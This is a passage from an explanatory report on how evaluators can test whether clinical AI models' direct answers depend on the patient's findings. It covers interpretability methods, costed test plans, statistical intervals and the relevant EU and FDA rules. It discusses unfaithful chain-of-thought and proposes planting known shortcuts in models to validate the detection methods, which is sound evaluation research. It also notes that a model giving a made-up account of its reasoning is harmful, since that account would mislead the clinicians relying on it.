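The gains at strength 2 were statistically significant on MedQA and PubMedQA. Two reviewers labelled the top 15 features by function, such as focusing on important clinical clues or following treatment protocols, and matched these to the types of error.

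Better accuracy does not show that the labels are right. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could lead it to recheck its work and get more answers right without representing anything about clinical clues. Liu and colleagues argue that length does not explain the gain, because longer replies were not more accurate within each condition. But models tend to write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit from writing more. Their better argument is that raising the strength from 2 to 4 made the replies much longer but barely changed accuracy. They did not strengthen random features for comparison, so some of the gain could come from any disturbance of this size. They also acknowledge not having shown that strengthening a feature fixes the type of error it supposedly matches.

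Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They examined features that distinguish reasoning from ordinary text in several models, including the same distilled model at the same layer. Inserting a few typical words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. In the distilled model, 77 of 100 features activated on one set of texts and 59 on another. They then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It found ordinary text that activated them and reworded reasoning that did not, and it classified none of them as genuine reasoning features.

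Ma and colleagues used a different autoencoder and a strict definition, so they have not refuted the medical labels. A feature could respond to typical words and still contribute to reasoning. But their results show that each label should be tested separately. If a feature helps the model focus on important clues, strengthening it should help on vignettes with distracting details and make little difference on questions that ask for a single fact. The feature should also stay active when someone rewords the vignette.

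The model in the medical study wrote an average of more than 1,600 tokens of reasoning per question on MedQA. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with the reasoning suppressed to learn anything about one-letter answers.

### Limits of these interventions

Backup pathways can hide a cause when only one pathway is suppressed, much as redundant written steps can. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes to the answer on almost every prompt. Marinescu and colleagues could remove single layers from Llama and GPT-OSS-120B with little damage to the replies. If suppressing "cisplatin" leaves the answer at D, the model may still have used the drug but also had a direct link from bladder cancer to DNA. The evaluator can suppress both routes together, or restore each one separately in an altered run, but only after finding them.

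An intervention can also put the model into a state that no real question would produce, and its behaviour there may not reflect how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their normal range to change an answer. Copying a state from a matched vignette is safer because the model produced that state itself, but combining it with the rest of the altered run is still artificial.

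Attribution graphs take the model's attention as given, so on a multiple-choice question they can show what information reached the answer position but not why the model attended to a particular option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a newer method that uses a single forward pass, without a replacement model, to trace the signals that direct attention. Ordinary patching avoids the problem because the original model recomputes its attention after the patch.

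Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. At an hour and a half per graph, analyzing the MedQA test set would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and most of the graphs might reveal little. Patching is easier to automate, but someone still has to write and check the matched vignettes. A realistic study would cover a few dozen questions, chosen at random to avoid favoring cases that are easy to interpret.

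Free tools have reduced the technical work. *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and lets users change features, if someone has already trained the replacement features for that model. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups.

These methods require the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues could study Haiku because they worked at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot repeat the preeclampsia experiment on it unless the company gives them access.

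## Combining the tests and deciding what they justify

Every test of a one-letter answer rules out some explanations and leaves others open, so an evaluator has to combine several. The order matters because a quick test can make a slow one unnecessary. If a model still answers "D" after the evaluator changes the findings to make C correct, the evaluator has little reason to spend weeks searching the model's hidden states for "cisplatin".

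### A plan for each level of access

The evaluator should first write down the claim to test. Text access is enough to test whether the model answers from the patient's findings, but the evaluator needs the weights to test whether the model infers a drug that the question doesn't name and uses that inference to choose an answer letter.

| Access | Tests, in order | Rough cost for 500 questions | Result that ends the inquiry |
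|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Token counts and a forced letter; the same prompt again; shuffled options and free text; clinical edits on 100 questions | 8,500 calls, 40 clinician hours | The model keeps its old answer after most edits that make another option right |
| Text with probabilities | The same tests, with the lead of one option over another measured each time | 4,000 calls, 40 clinician hours | Decisive edits change the lead no more than harmless ones do |
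| Full weights | All of the above; a probe with its controls; patching in both directions on 30 matched pairs | The above, plus one or two months of a researcher's time | Swapping the intermediate concept changes the answer to match, and control patches do not |

The costs are estimates. Most of the text-only calls go to the clinical edits, where running five versions of 100 questions ten times each takes 5,000 calls. If probabilities are available, one call per version is enough, which reduces the 5,000 calls to 500. At half a cent per call, 8,500 calls cost about $43. If two clinicians each spend three minutes per edit on 400 edits, they need 40 hours in total, which costs $6,000 at $150 an hour. It therefore makes sense to repeat runs freely but choose carefully which questions to edit.

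For replies that do contain steps, Basu and Chakraborty give a cost of $1 to $2 for step-level tests. Testing 500 replies of six steps each takes 7,500 calls, so this works out to only about 0.02 cents per call. An expensive model could cost many times more.

Patching needs more compute but is still practical. For GPT-OSS-120B, testing 30 pairs in both directions, at 7,200 runs per pair in each direction, takes 432,000 forward passes, or six hours at an assumed 20 passes a second. The researcher spends most of the time writing matched vignettes and checking the controls.

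Two other results limit what the evaluator can learn. If the token counts show hidden reasoning that the provider won't release, the evaluator can still measure how the answer depends on the findings, but can't say what the model does in a single pass. And if the evaluator has only text access and the model responds correctly to every edit, the evaluator will learn little from more edits of the same kind.

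### Readings that each pattern leaves open

| Pattern of results | Readings still open |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to findings, stable under rewording, intermediate concept present and causally used | The model used the concept on these questions, perhaps alongside a direct association |
| Sensitive to findings and stable under rewording, with no access to hidden states | The model inferred the concept, or it learned to link the findings directly to the answer |
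| Sensitive to findings, concept present, but altering it changes nothing | The model doesn't use the concept, a backup route replaces it, or the probe found the wrong direction |
| Sensitive to findings, but the probe finds no concept | The model stores the concept in another form or at another position, or goes straight to the answer |
| Same letter after decisive edits | The model remembers the question, relies on a clue that the edit left in place, or failed to understand the new finding |
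| Right with the options, wrong in free text | The model works from the options, the question makes no sense without them, or the marking is too strict |
| Letter changes as often after harmless edits as after decisive ones | The model is guessing, its answers vary from run to run, or the software misreads them |

When two tests disagree, the evaluator should first suspect a problem with the test materials. Suppose the model's answer letter changes with the findings, but a patch at the end of the hearing test result has no effect. Before concluding that the model ignores the drug, the evaluator should recheck the pair of vignettes, including whether a later sentence repeats the clue.

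### Intervals, repeated edits and thresholds

Small samples leave wide margins of error, especially for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval handles such rates well. For an observed share p in n independent trials, it runs between:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If an intervention changes 18 answers out of 30, the share is 60% and the interval runs from 42% to 75%.

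If no changes appear in n trials, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on the true rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 trials with no changes, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 3.7%, because it allows for error on both sides.

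Both methods assume independent trials. Four edits to one question are not independent, since a model that has memorised the question may ignore all four. Ten reruns of ten questions are not 100 trials either. A simple correction reduces the sample size:

effective n = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

Here m is the number of edits per question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. With 160 edits, two per question, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 107. The evaluator can also resample whole questions with replacement a few thousand times, recalculating the score each time to see how much it varies.

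Basu and Chakraborty avoid the worst version of this error. They report a necessity of 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on film reviews, with an interval of 0% to 0.7% based on the 500 reviews rather than the thousands of steps within them. They treat each review as a yes-or-no result, although its necessity score can be a fraction. That probably makes the interval a little too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

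The evaluator also has to choose thresholds before seeing the results, because the choice can change them substantially. For example, *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark for questions about images, counts a correct answer as a shortcut if a judge's score for its reasoning is at or below a cutoff. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate is 0% with a cutoff of 0.4, 25% with 0.5 and 32% with 0.7. The judge gives only a few distinct scores, so a small change in the cutoff can reclassify a quarter of the answers.

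A score close to a threshold should be reported with its confidence interval. Basu and Chakraborty class MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning on 427 mathematics problems as decorative because its necessity, 28.4%, is below their 30% threshold. The Wilson interval is 24% to 33%, which includes the threshold, so the label is uncertain.

### An invented evaluation of 500 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. An open-weight model answers 310 of 500 questions with one letter. On the other 190, it writes at least two steps, and the average necessity of those steps is 5%.

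The evaluator should report this as 5% on 190 questions, with 310 (62%) not assessed. Counting the 310 as zeros would lower the average to 1.9%, although nobody has tested them. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the population behind every faithfulness score, and the population here shrinks at each stage:

| Stage | Questions left | Reason for the loss |
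|---|---|---|
| All questions | 500 | |
| One-letter reply | 310 | 190 replies had written steps |
| No hidden reasoning in the raw output | 220 | 90 replies had some |
| Random sample for clinical edits | 100 | Clinician time |
| Usable edits | 90 | 10 questions had flaws or allowed no sensible edit |
| Original answer correct | 80 | 10 answers were wrong |

Each of the last 80 questions gets two edits that should change the answer and two that should not. Thirty of these questions also have an unnamed diagnosis or drug and a matched vignette for patching. The evaluator decided beforehand to examine the hidden states only if the lower end of the interval for responsiveness is above 70%.

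| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Not assessed, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of written steps | 5% | 3% to 9% | 310 (62%) |
| Responsiveness to decisive edits | 136 of 160 (85%) | 77% to 91% | 420 (84%) |
| Stability under harmless edits | 152 of 160 (95%) | 89% to 98% | 420 (84%) |
| Answer follows a swapped concept | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42% to 75% | 470 (94%) |

The intervals for the edits use the effective sample of 107. Responsiveness passes the threshold, so the evaluator goes on to patching.

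These results justify saying that the model's direct answers usually depend on the findings. The evaluator drew the 100 questions at random, so 85% is a reasonable estimate for similar questions among the 120 that nobody edited. The estimate doesn't apply to the 280 questions on which the model wrote visible or hidden reasoning. There is good evidence that the model used the intermediate concept on 18 questions. It may have used the concept on the other 12 by a route the patch missed, so the evaluator should report those 12 as unresolved.

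The last exclusion, which removes wrong answers, can distort a score. Suppose a weaker model makes the proper inference on 40% of questions and always gets those right, while a shortcut gives it the right letter on half of the others. It gets 70% right overall. Proper inference then accounts for 57% of its right answers (40 ÷ 70), but only 40% of all its answers. *Correctness Conditioning* derives the size of this gap. The gap shrinks as the shortcut succeeds more often, and if the model's overall accuracy were 95%, the two figures would be 42% and 40%. Excluding wrong answers therefore matters less for the best models on MedQA than for weak models or hard questions.

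### Checking the tests on models with planted shortcuts

An evaluator rarely knows how a real model reached its answer, so it is hard to say how often these tests are wrong. One solution is to train a model to use a known shortcut and see whether the tests find it:

1. Train one copy of an open-weight model on vignettes in which an irrelevant detail, such as arriving by taxi, always accompanies DNA cross-linking as the right answer.
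2. Train a second copy on the same vignettes with the detail added at random.
3. Write new cases in which the detail suggests one option and the findings another. Check that the first copy follows the detail and the second follows the findings.
4. Give both copies, unlabelled, to someone who runs the whole plan.
5. Repeat this with other shortcuts, and count how often the tests catch a shortcut and how often they raise a false alarm.

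How far a flag can be trusted depends on both the tests' detection rate and their false-positive rate. Suppose the tests flag 90% of models that rely on a shortcut and 10% of those that don't. If one in ten real models relies on a shortcut, then among 1,000 real models the tests would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that do and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 that don't, so only half the flags would be right.

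The tests should also detect proper inference. To check this, the evaluator can train a model on invented drugs and mechanisms, so that it can reach the answer only by first identifying the drug. If patching fails to find the drug in this model, then failing to find it in a real model is only weak evidence that the real model skipped that step. An easier check is to put wrong hints in the prompt, which changed most answers when Afolabi and colleagues tried it. The evaluator knows that the hint caused the change and can see which tests detect it. Planted shortcuts and hints are probably cruder than the shortcuts a model learns by itself, so the tests' success rate on them is an upper limit on what to expect for learned shortcuts.

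Published checks of this kind are few, and their results are hard to transfer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial data in which some examples contained a shortcut. Throughout training, one measure of unfaithfulness stayed higher on the shortcut examples than on the full data, as expected if the models were using the shortcut. But the researchers relied on the same kind of measure to infer that the models were probably using it, so the check is partly circular.

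A larger comparison relies on human labels. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, and two experts marked which were unfaithful. They then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful ones. The F1 score combines the share of flagged chains that are truly unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method catches, and 100 is perfect. These are some results on biomedical questions:

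| Model | Random guessing | Removing steps | Tracing the answer's logits | A language model judging the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 | 37.0 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.8 | 20.0 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.5 | 13.2 | – | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 66.7 | – | 42.5 |

Removing steps did worse than random guessing for three of the four models. Shen and colleagues conclude that logit-based methods are the worst overall and that language-model judges are the best. The table only partly supports this, since one logit-based method ranked second of the eleven methods for Llama.

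The labels are a bigger problem, because the experts decided what was unfaithful by reading the chains, a practice Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. A language model that reads the same text will tend to agree with the experts, even if both are wrong about what produced the answer. The low scores for removing steps are therefore weak evidence against that method.

Neither study planted a shortcut in a model that answers clinical exam questions, and perhaps no study has yet. Until one does, an evaluator can't know the error rate for any pattern in the table of readings.

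### What regulators ask for

Basu and Chakraborty write that Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and conclude that the explanations of most leading models fall short of this. The phrase does not appear in that article. It comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The GDPR's own Article 13 contains the phrase, which may explain the mistake.

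The AI Act's own Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which has the wording as of July 2026, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for that organisation to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose, accuracy and robustness;
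- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks;
- "where applicable", its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Nothing in this list requires a written chain of reasoning for each answer, so a model that replies only "D" could probably comply if its instructions were good enough. The evaluator's results would be useful in those instructions. For example, if edits show that a model overlooks drug side effects when the cancer type is familiar, that is a known circumstance that affects its accuracy.

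Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage. Medical devices fall under Annex I, according to the compliance website Secure Privacy, so Article 86 would not cover a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

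The high-risk requirements, including Article 13, don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. A 2026 amendment postponed the original dates by 16 and 12 months respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

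The GDPR phrase has a more concrete meaning for automated decisions. In the Austrian case, a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation closely resembles a clinical edit, and an evaluator can produce it for a model that writes no reasoning. However, the GDPR provision is aimed at automated decisions, so it may not apply when a doctor considers the model's answer and then decides.

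FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria that such software must meet for US law to exclude it from regulation as a medical device. Under the fourth, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. It also recommends that the output give relevant information about the individual patient and note any missing data. A bare "D" has none of this, so the developer would have to supply it alongside the letter. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The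 FDA also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that fails the criteria isn't banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

A reviewable basis is different from a faithful explanation. Suppose the software shows a guideline on bladder cancer chemotherapy, the patient's hearing test and a note that cisplatin damages hearing. A clinician could use these to confirm that D is right, even if the model chose D by associating "bladder" with "DNA". However, the guidance also says that it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A made-up account of this would mislead the clinician, so the tests of edits and hidden states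 become relevant.

### Clinical outcomes and knowledge of mechanism

Someone could accept all these methods and still object that they produce the wrong kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone understood how it relieves pain, because it worked. On this view, a hospital should run a trial comparing patients treated with and without the model's help. If patients do better with the model, its mechanism hardly matters. Even a well-mapped "cisplatin" feature would not justify using a model that leaves patients worse off.

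The objection is especially strong against tests based on exam questions. In their review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse. If exam scores transfer poorly to real cases, findings about how models answer exam questions may too.

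Results from edits, probes or patching cannot alone justify using a model on patients, because they cannot show that patients benefit. That also depends on how doctors respond to the model's answers. But a trial mostly measures average effects in the patients it enrols, so it can miss rare failures. If a shortcut fails in one patient in 1,000, the rule of three implies that a trial would need about 3,000 patients without a single failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. An evaluator can write the rare case, such as heart failure after doxorubicin, in a few minutes and check the model's answer.

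The comparison with aspirin also fails over time, because aspirin stays the same molecule while a company can replace a hosted model within months. A hospital's patients, drugs and record systems change too. Staff then have to judge whether an old trial still applies. If they knew that the model relied on the type of cancer and ignored side effects, they would know to test it again when a new chemotherapy regimen is introduced.

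This is a reason to run the text-only plan before a trial. It can be done in a few weeks, and an evaluator can use the failures to choose which patients the trial must include and which errors staff should watch for afterwards. There is less reason to study hidden states in every product, because the methods for doing so have worked on only a small number of medical questions and their error rates are unknown. They are most useful when a model passes the clinical edits but a wrong answer on an unusual patient would do serious harm.
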